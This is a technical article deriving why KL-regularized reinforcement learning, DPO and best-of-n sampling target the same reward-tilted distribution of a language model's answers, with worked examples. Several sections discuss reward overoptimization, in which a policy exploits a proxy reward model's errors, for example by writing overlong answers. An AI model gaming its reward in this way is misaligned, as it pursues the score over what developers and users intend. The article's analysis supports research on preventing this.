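# The shared optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and best-of-n sampling

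## Language models, rewards and the three methods

KL-regularized reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-n sampling are three methods for making a language model's answers score higher on some measure of quality. Developers apply them after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The score usually comes from a second model fitted to human judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning has the language model write answers and changes its weights to make those that score well more likely. DPO also changes the weights, but it trains on a fixed collection of answers that people have already compared. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

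In the ideal case, all three methods produce nearly the same distribution of answers, which is the original model's distribution reweighted towards high scores. If they share this optimum, any difference in safety would come from the ways real training and sampling fall short of the ideal, such as limited data or an optimizer that stops early. This would count against the view, held by many people, that best-of-n sampling is safer than reinforcement learning because it can return only text that the original model might have written.

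### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and asks the model for the probabilities of the next. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response y, made up of m tokens, as the product of these steps:

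π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A language model generates a response one token at a time. If it gives the successive tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it produces that response 9% of the time. For each prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. The theory of the three methods treats the model as this distribution.

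In reinforcement learning, such an object is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each situation. In a game or a robotics task, each action changes the situation, and the policy must then act again. The standard language-model setting is simpler, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The situation is a prompt from a dataset, and the action is the entire response. The response receives a single reward and does not determine the next prompt. Conversations and agents that act over many steps need a longer-horizon version of this setup.

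The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reward optimization. It is usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. All three methods start from it.

### From pairwise judgments to a reward

Few people can say how many points an answer deserves, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual procedure therefore draws two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model and asks a human labeler to choose. To turn many such choices into a numerical score, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and sets the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ at

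P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A lead of one unit wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three units wins 95%.

The formula can also describe a judge who perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. As Zeng and colleagues note, the choice probabilities are exactly those above if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). Economists and psychologists used this model long before language models existed to describe how people choose between modes of transport or tell stimuli apart. When two rewards are close, such a judge often picks the option with the lower one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026)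 simulated this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by drawing labels for 300,000 pairs from the Bradley-Terry formula, using rewards from a large reward model. In their simulation, 33.6% of the labels differed from those a noiseless judge would have given.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. We can therefore learn from comparisons how good a prompt's responses are relative to one another, but not whether they are good or bad overall.

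A reward model is a network that estimates r. It is typically a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

which shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other one.

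### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes. It is only an estimate of the true reward, which is what the designers want. The two differ because the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it may have learned to score a feature that accompanies quality in its training data but not elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and an optimizer will then produce answers that are far too long.

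Measuring the gap with human labelers is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a synthetic setup that many researchers have since copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human labelers and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Overoptimization is what happens past that turning point, when the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. In 2026 Aouad and colleagues used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

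Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model, as Lambert points out, does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy is an imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can also depart from what people intend, for instance when labelers choose an answer that merely looks right. Their gold-model experiments leave out this second gap.

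### KL divergence and the penalty on it

To say how far optimization has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, the divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, and a reference policy that gives each of them 50%. A new policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Its divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Had the new policy kept the even split, the divergence would be zero.

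KL divergence is especially large when the new policy makes a rare response common. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives A 99% and B 1%, and the new policy gives each 50%. The probabilities have moved by 49 percentage points, compared with 40 in the first example, but the divergence is 1.61 nats, over four times as large. The divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy could never produce. The order of the two policies also matters. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although researchers often call it one.

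A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice the software estimates the KL divergence by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over them.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning subtracts this divergence from the reward. It looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, r is the proxy reward, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β holds the policy close to the reference, and a small β lets it move further in pursuit of reward.

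The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was fitted to. In the standard account, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In early work on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid and to encourage varied, coherent text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise used it to keep summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

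Many developers now train reasoning models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert reports that many of these training recipes omit the KL penalty, so results about the penalized objective do not automatically apply to them.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

KL-regularized reinforcement learning requires a reference policy, a reward model, a set of prompts and a value of β. The policy begins as a copy of the reference. In each round, it generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software applies the KL penalty. A policy-gradient update then changes the weights to make responses with better-than-expected rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO)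 trains an additional network to predict the reward, and it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a small factor in one round. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces this network with a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each round uses fresh responses from the updated policy, so the training data change as the policy does. Training produces a new set of weights, and the resulting model generates a single response to each query.

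DPO takes a reference policy, a value of β and a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. The loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, but with the implicit reward, β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], in place of the reward. Minimizing this loss is ordinary supervised learning. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has more influence on the update when the implicit reward ranks its responses in the wrong order. Ideally the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. The output is again a new set of weights. DPO can still overoptimize, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling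 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plotted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against KL divergence for DPO and similar methods, and the results fitted the type of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling takes a reference policy, a reward model and a number n. For each query, the reference policy generates n responses independently, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the first. The method involves no training, but every answer requires extra computation, which grows in proportion to n. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computation on a query. In experiments, Gao and colleagues increased n to 60,000. Some researchers call the method rejection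 sampling, while others reserve that name for a variant in which developers fine-tune the model on the winning responses. Plain best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the reference policy and the selection step together form a new policy, with its own probability for every response and its own KL divergence from the reference.

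## The distribution that KL-regularized reinforcement learning aims at

For a single prompt x, KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If any distribution over responses is allowed, the exact optimum is found by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This reward-tilted distribution is written π*.

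### Deriving the optimum

Start by writing down the candidate:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

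Now substitute this for r in the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel. Since β log Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the sum, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π*(y | x)] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z(x). With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately, because an unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for one prompt without affecting another.

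*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with calculus and lists the conditions it needs. β must be positive, the rewards must have an upper bound so that Z is finite, and the reference policy must give some probability to every response the new policy can produce. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

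The rewritten objective also measures how far any other policy is from the best:

β log Z(x) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*)

A policy's shortfall is exactly β times its divergence from π*, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists as a "standard fact". This divergence is measured from the policy to π*, while the penalty in the objective is measured from the policy to the reference. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it sums over all possible responses, but it cancels when we compare policies under the same reward and β. The policy with the higher reward minus penalty is therefore closer to π*. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses reward minus penalty to compare training methods.

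### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(reward) | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 3.428, and dividing its entries by Z gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.75 under the reference policy to 1.76 under π*, and the KL divergence of π* from the reference policy is 0.53 nats. The objective is therefore 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, which equals log 3.428, consistent with the derivation.

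Other policies fall short of the optimum by the predicted amounts. The reference policy incurs no penalty and scores 0.75, so its shortfall is 0.48, which is also its divergence from π*. A policy that always returns D gets the top reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference is log 20, or 3.00 nats. With β = 1, its objective is therefore almost zero, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.75.

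Z disappears from the ratio of two responses' probabilities:

π*(D) / π*(A) = [π_ref(D) / π_ref(A)] × exp((3 − 0)/β)

In the reference policy, D is a tenth as likely as A. D's reward is three units higher, which multiplies that ratio by 20, so D is twice as likely as A under π*. Only differences in reward affect π*, so adding 10 to all four rewards would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter here that preference comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant.

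If the proxy reward is wrong, the policy that is optimal for it can score worse on the true objective than the reference policy does. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measure the harm by how far this policy falls short of the best possible score on the true objective. The shortfall is β times the policy's KL divergence from the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Suppose the proxy is wrong about D, whose true reward is 0. The policy in the last column then scores 0.35 on the true objective, compared with 0.60 for the reference policy and a best possible score of 0.91.

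### Large β, small β and a fixed KL budget

The table shows the optimum for the same four responses as β falls.

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

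As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches one for every response and the optimum returns to the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, reward alone does not determine how to divide the probability between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with even a tiny KL penalty, the tied responses keep the odds they had in the reference policy. If C and D both had a reward of 3, the small-β limit would give C 75% and D 25%.

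Ties in reward are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). According to *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), recent work using GRPO with checkable rewards has lowered β from 0.04 to 0.001 where it has kept the KL penalty. Even β = 0.04 multiplies the odds by about 72 billion, so the optimal policy is practically the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two correct answers keep their original odds relative to each other at this optimum, although developers rarely train a model until it converges.

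The mean reward under π* rises as β falls, unless all responses have the same reward. Its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*. The mean of a second score, such as the true reward, changes at a rate equal to that score's covariance with the optimized reward, so it rises only while the two are positively correlated. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for a response. In that case, π* is obtained by raising each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaling. They sampled approximately from such a distribution, with a power of 4, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 51% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For a network with random weights, the log-probabilities also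 rose, but accuracy stayed at zero because likelihood was unrelated to correctness.

Instead of choosing a penalty, a developer could limit the KL divergence from the reference policy and maximize mean reward within that limit. The solution is again a reward-tilted distribution. Suppose the optimal policy for some β is exactly ε nats from the reference. Any other policy within ε nats has an objective value no higher and a penalty no larger, so its mean reward cannot be higher either. In the example, no policy within 0.53 nats of the reference can have a mean reward above 1.76. A limit above 3.00 nats would have no effect, since the policy that always returns D is already within it.

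*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that each KL budget has a single best policy and calls the set of these policies the aligned family. Decreasing β therefore traces the best available trade-off between reward and divergence, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes. That paper and Dandapanthula et al. both use β for the quantity written 1/β here.

### The reference policy as a prior

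The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the method should be understood this way. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) plays the role of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

The analogy is exact for some rewards. If r is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and β = 1, then exp(r) is that probability and π* is the reference policy conditioned on the response being inoffensive. This reading requires r to be at most zero, because a probability cannot exceed one. Any reward with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this requirement, since subtracting a constant does not change π*. Halving β squares exp(r), which has the same effect as conditioning on a second, independent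 piece of identical evidence.

This reading suggests a way to sample from π* without training. In the four-response example, we draw a response from the reference policy and accept it with probability exp(r − 3), where r is its reward and 3 is the highest reward. We always accept D, and we accept C 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. If we reject a response, we draw again. The accepted responses follow π* exactly, and we accept about one draw in six. Best-of-n sampling uses a different selection rule, so it produces a somewhat different distribution.

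Reinforcement learning is another way to approximate the same posterior, π*. It adjusts a network's weights to bring its distribution closer to π*, which statisticians call variational inference. Up to scaling by β, the objective J is the evidence lower bound, the quantity that variational inference maximizes. This bound is below the log of the total evidence, log Z, by exactly KL(π ‖ π*). Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the question of which distribution developers want from how they approximate it. Training can go wrong because the reward defines a bad target, or because the optimizer does not reach a good one.

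For most learned rewards, however, the Bayesian interpretation is only an analogy, and the derivation of π* does not depend on it. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" because it is not the probability of any observed data. A reward fitted to pairwise choices models how often one response is preferred to another, not the log-probability that a response is good. Under the stricter test in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026), an update counts as a true posterior only if a single joint probability distribution generates both the prior and the evidence.

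Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to defend the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy collapses onto the highest-reward response. They consider this a flaw in the objective even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should keep a varied distribution of outputs.

Some alignment researchers disagree, arguing that most tasks call for the best answer rather than a spread of answers, and that the best action is rarely random. They think a developer who wants ten different drafts should reward variety directly, since closeness to the original model's text is a poor measure of variety. On this view, the KL penalty is useful mainly during training, where it keeps the policy exploring and slows its change so that the reward model stays accurate on its outputs.

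Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that in translation or summarization a user may care about only one output, but they give two reasons to keep the full distribution. First, the distribution shows how uncertain the model is. Second, the single most likely output is often poor, so procedures that use many outputs do better. The second reason only partly answers the objection, because the objectors want the response with the highest reward, which may not be the most likely one.

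A better reply is that nobody has a perfect reward. If the scores in the four-response example are right, the optimum at β = 1 is wasteful, since it returns the worst answer 15% of the time and the best one only 29%. But spreading probability across the responses limits the damage if D's score is a mistake. The case for a small β therefore depends on how much the developers trust the reward at its highest values. Those who doubt that human feedback will ever be reliable on hard questions have a lasting reason to stay near the reference policy, while those who expect better rewards can treat the penalty as temporary.

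### One β across many prompts

Developers usually set a single β for a whole training run, but rewards vary much more for some prompts than for others. If a second prompt has the same four reference probabilities but rewards half as far apart, at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, its optimum with β = 1 lies 0.12 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.53 for the original prompt. If the rewards are twice as far apart as in the original, at 0, 2, 4 and 6, the optimum lies 1.65 nats away.

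When β is large, the divergence is approximately

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ Var(r) / (2β²)

where the variance is taken over the reference policy's responses. This follows from an expansion in Zhang's paper, in which β log Z is about the mean reward plus Var(r)/(2β). The tilt raises the mean reward by about Var(r)/β, and the penalty takes back half of the gain. Doubling the differences in reward therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

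The same approximation suggests why the mean reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in some training runs, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues write the Bayesian view does not yet explain. If the gain in reward is Var(r)/β and the divergence is Var(r)/(2β²), then the gain equals √(2 Var(r)) times the square root of the divergence. A policy that stays close to the optimal trade-off would show this pattern early in training, though real runs may not stay close to it.

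The approximation fails when β is small. Suppose two prompts have right-or-wrong rewards, and the reference policy answers the first correctly half the time and the second 1% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum moves further from the reference policy on the first prompt, by 0.11 nats compared with 0.01, because its reward is more variable. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes success almost certain on both prompts. The KL is then only 0.69 nats for the first prompt but 4.56 for the second, because making a rare response common requires a larger change from the reference policy. Differences this large can be lost when KL is averaged over a training run.

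These differences follow from the objective. A single β sets the same exchange rate between reward and nats on every prompt, which by the budget argument above yields the highest average reward for a given average divergence. This is sensible if a unit of reward means the same thing on every prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward differences are large where labelers agree strongly, so the optimal policy tends to move furthest from the reference policy on those prompts. If the labelers share a mistaken preference, their agreement pushes the policy further in the wrong direction.

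Some training methods do not use a single fixed β. *EXPO* (2026) argues that no fixed value suits both easy and hard batches of problems, and it rescales β according to the model's accuracy on the current batch. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives each starting point the same KL budget, measured from the current policy, and solves for the tilt strength that uses the whole budget. When a few attempts have far higher rewards than the rest, the resulting tilt is gentler, so those attempts cannot dominate the update. Both methods change the target as well as how training approaches it, so the optimum for a single β no longer describes their target.

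### When chance affects the outcome

So far the model has chosen every token of the response. In that case, the optimum also has a simple form one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* assigns each unfinished response h the value

V(h) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(V/β), with V taken after adding that token, and rescales. High-reward completions count for far more in V than they would in an ordinary average. This optimism is justified, because the optimal policy will itself steer towards those completions.

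An agent that searches the web, runs code or talks to a user controls only its own actions. An episode also contains the environment's responses, some of which depend on chance. Multiplying the probability of every episode by exp(r/β) would also make lucky events more likely, which no policy can do.

Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses between a safe action, which always earns 1, and a gamble, which earns 3 or −3 on the toss of a fair coin. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. Tilting the distribution over whole episodes gives the gamble 79% of the probability, and the gamble wins in nearly all of those episodes. An agent that chose actions with these probabilities would still face a fair coin, so its mean reward would be 0.21, below the reference policy's 0.5.

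The correct optimal policy reweights each action according to its expected reward, which is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble. It gambles 27% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.73. The KL penalty needs no adjustment, because the coin's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the log-ratio.

Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that conditioning on a good outcome produces risk-seeking behavior because it treats the agent as if it could partly control the world's randomness. Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the policy. The calculation then works backwards from the end of an episode, taking an ordinary average over chance events and an exponentially weighted average only over the agent's own choices. The resulting policy still tilts the reference policy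 at each step, but the tilt depends on the expected value of what follows.

The formula π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β) therefore holds for a model that writes a complete response, including any reasoning before the answer. It also holds for an agent whose tools always return the same output after the same history, as a calculator does. For an agent whose environment can respond differently after the same history, KL-regularized reinforcement learning still has a well-defined optimum, but reweighting whole episodes by exp(r/β) does not give it.

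## How direct preference optimization reaches the same distribution

In the ideal case, DPO reaches π* without a separate reward model. A policy and a reference policy together determine a reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so fitting the policy to people's choices also fits a reward model. The fitted policy is already the optimal one for that reward.

### From a reward to a loss on policies

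Rafailov and colleagues start from the expression for the reward that already appeared in the derivation of π*:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is unknown, but β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison. When we substitute the equation into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only reward differences, the term cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

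The reward no longer appears. The formula predicts people's choices from the probabilities that two policies give to the two responses. We do not know π*, so the last step is to put a trainable policy π in its place and look for the π that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

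The DPO loss for each preference pair depends on only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained policy and the reference policy. The normalizing constant also cancels when labelers rank more than two responses, under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry.

The table gives the implicit reward of each response under π* in the four-response example, with β = 1.

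| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | π* / π_ref | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.29 | −1.23 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.238 | 0.79 | −0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.323 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.293 | 5.86 | 1.77 |

Each implicit reward is the original reward minus log Z, where log Z is 1.23 in this example. The implicit rewards of D and A differ by 1.77 − (−1.23) = 3, the same as the original gap. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers D to A is σ(3), or 0.953, which is also what the Bradley-Terry model gives for the original rewards.

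Comparisons between responses determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that identifying a single reward function from the data requires fixing the reward of one response. DPO instead fixes the constant by requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, then among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. The change of variables therefore does not rule out any pattern of preferences that an ordinary reward model could express.

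### Why the infinite-data loss has its minimum at π*

The derivation shows that π* predicts the choices correctly. It remains to show that minimizing the loss leads to π* and nowhere else. Take one pair of responses, y and y′, and suppose that labelers prefer y with probability p. Let u be the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. With unlimited labels for the pair, the average loss is

L(u) = −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

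The first term comes from the comparisons that y wins and the second from those it loses. The derivative is σ(u) − p, which increases with u, so the loss has a single minimum where σ(u) = p. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) equivalently states that the best predictor is the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which is infinite if one response always wins.

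Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so each pair's loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap equals the true reward gap. The policy π* meets this condition for every pair, so it also minimizes the total loss, however often each pair appears in the data.

Any other minimizer must match the true reward gap on every pair in the data. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain, these gaps determine the implicit rewards up to one constant. Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant, so the policy is π*.

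The comparisons that D loses stop training from raising its probability too far. At the correct gap of 3, the average loss on the D–A pair is 0.19 nats. If training widened the gap to 6, the loss on the 95.3% of comparisons that D wins would fall from 0.05 to almost zero, but the loss on the 4.7% that A wins would rise from 3.05 to 6.00, increasing the average to 0.29.

### What the proof assumes

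The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that labels are sampled from its probabilities, that comparisons connect all the responses directly or indirectly, that the policy class contains π*, and that training finds a global minimum of the loss.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when people rank the responses consistently. Suppose labelers prefer C to B 73% of the time and B to A 73% of the time. Each result implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between C and A should be 2, and C should win 88% of their comparisons. If C actually wins 95%, no set of rewards fits all three numbers. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. The total is zero for every triangle exactly when some set of rewards fits the preferences, and here it is −0.94. They show that the resulting error affects any method that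 gives each response a single score, so a larger network cannot remove it. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 77% for each of the first two pairs and 91% for C over A.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. This result holds whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry assumption is needed for the stronger conclusion that this optimum is the reward-tilted distribution for the reward that actually generated those choices.

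In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the DPO loss as a KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, plus a term that does not depend on the policy's predictions. They argue that DPO's target is not π*, because the training pairs come from a fixed dataset and not from the policy being trained. This does not follow in the ideal case, where some set of rewards fits the preferences. Drawing the pairs from another source changes how much weight each pair gets, but the same policy minimizes every pair's loss. If no set of rewards fits the preferences, the best compromise depends on those weights, so different datasets lead to different policies.

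If the comparisons don't connect all the responses, a policy can minimize the loss and still have a lower mean reward than the reference policy. For example, if labelers compare A only with B, and C only with D, the loss determines the ratio of A to B and the ratio of C to D, but not how to divide the probability between the two pairs. A policy that returns A 37.6% of the time, B 61.4%, C 0.5% and D 0.5% has the same infinite-data loss as π*. Its mean reward is 0.64, compared with 1.76 for π* and 0.75 for the reference policy. Adding comparisons between B and C would rule it out. Real preference data compare only a tiny share of the responses a language model can write, so much of what the labels leave undetermined depends on how the network generalizes.

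The two remaining assumptions are that the network can represent π* and that training finds the global minimum of the loss. If the network cannot represent π*, the minimum lies at some other policy. If the network could set the log-probability of every response freely, the loss would be convex and any local minimum would be global. In a real network, changing the weights affects the log-probabilities of many responses nonlinearly, so training is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

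### When one response always wins

Labels without noise cause a different problem. If people always prefer y to y′, then p = 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero whatever the value of β, even if a developer chose a large β to keep the policy close to the reference.

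At β = 10, for example, the optimum for the four responses is only 0.004 nats from the reference policy. Suppose that D wins every comparison with the other three responses. Minimizing the DPO loss then pushes D's probability towards 100%, where the policy is 3.00 nats from the reference, and the same happens at β = 100. A larger β reduces the change in log-probability needed for a given reward gap, but fitting these comparisons exactly requires an infinite gap, and therefore an infinite change at any β.

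Having few labels can produce the same effect even when true preferences are noisy. D should lose to A about once in 21 comparisons, so it has a 62% chance of winning all of the first ten. A pair with only one label always looks one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this makes overfitting a serious risk for language models, where possible responses vastly outnumber labels.

In an experiment with three actions, the data contained one comparison for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always choosing a for every value of β tested.

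The objection also applies to learned rewards. A perfectly flexible reward model fitted to one-sided labels would assign infinite reward gaps, and reinforcement learning on those rewards would also ignore β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning may still be more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then hold the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

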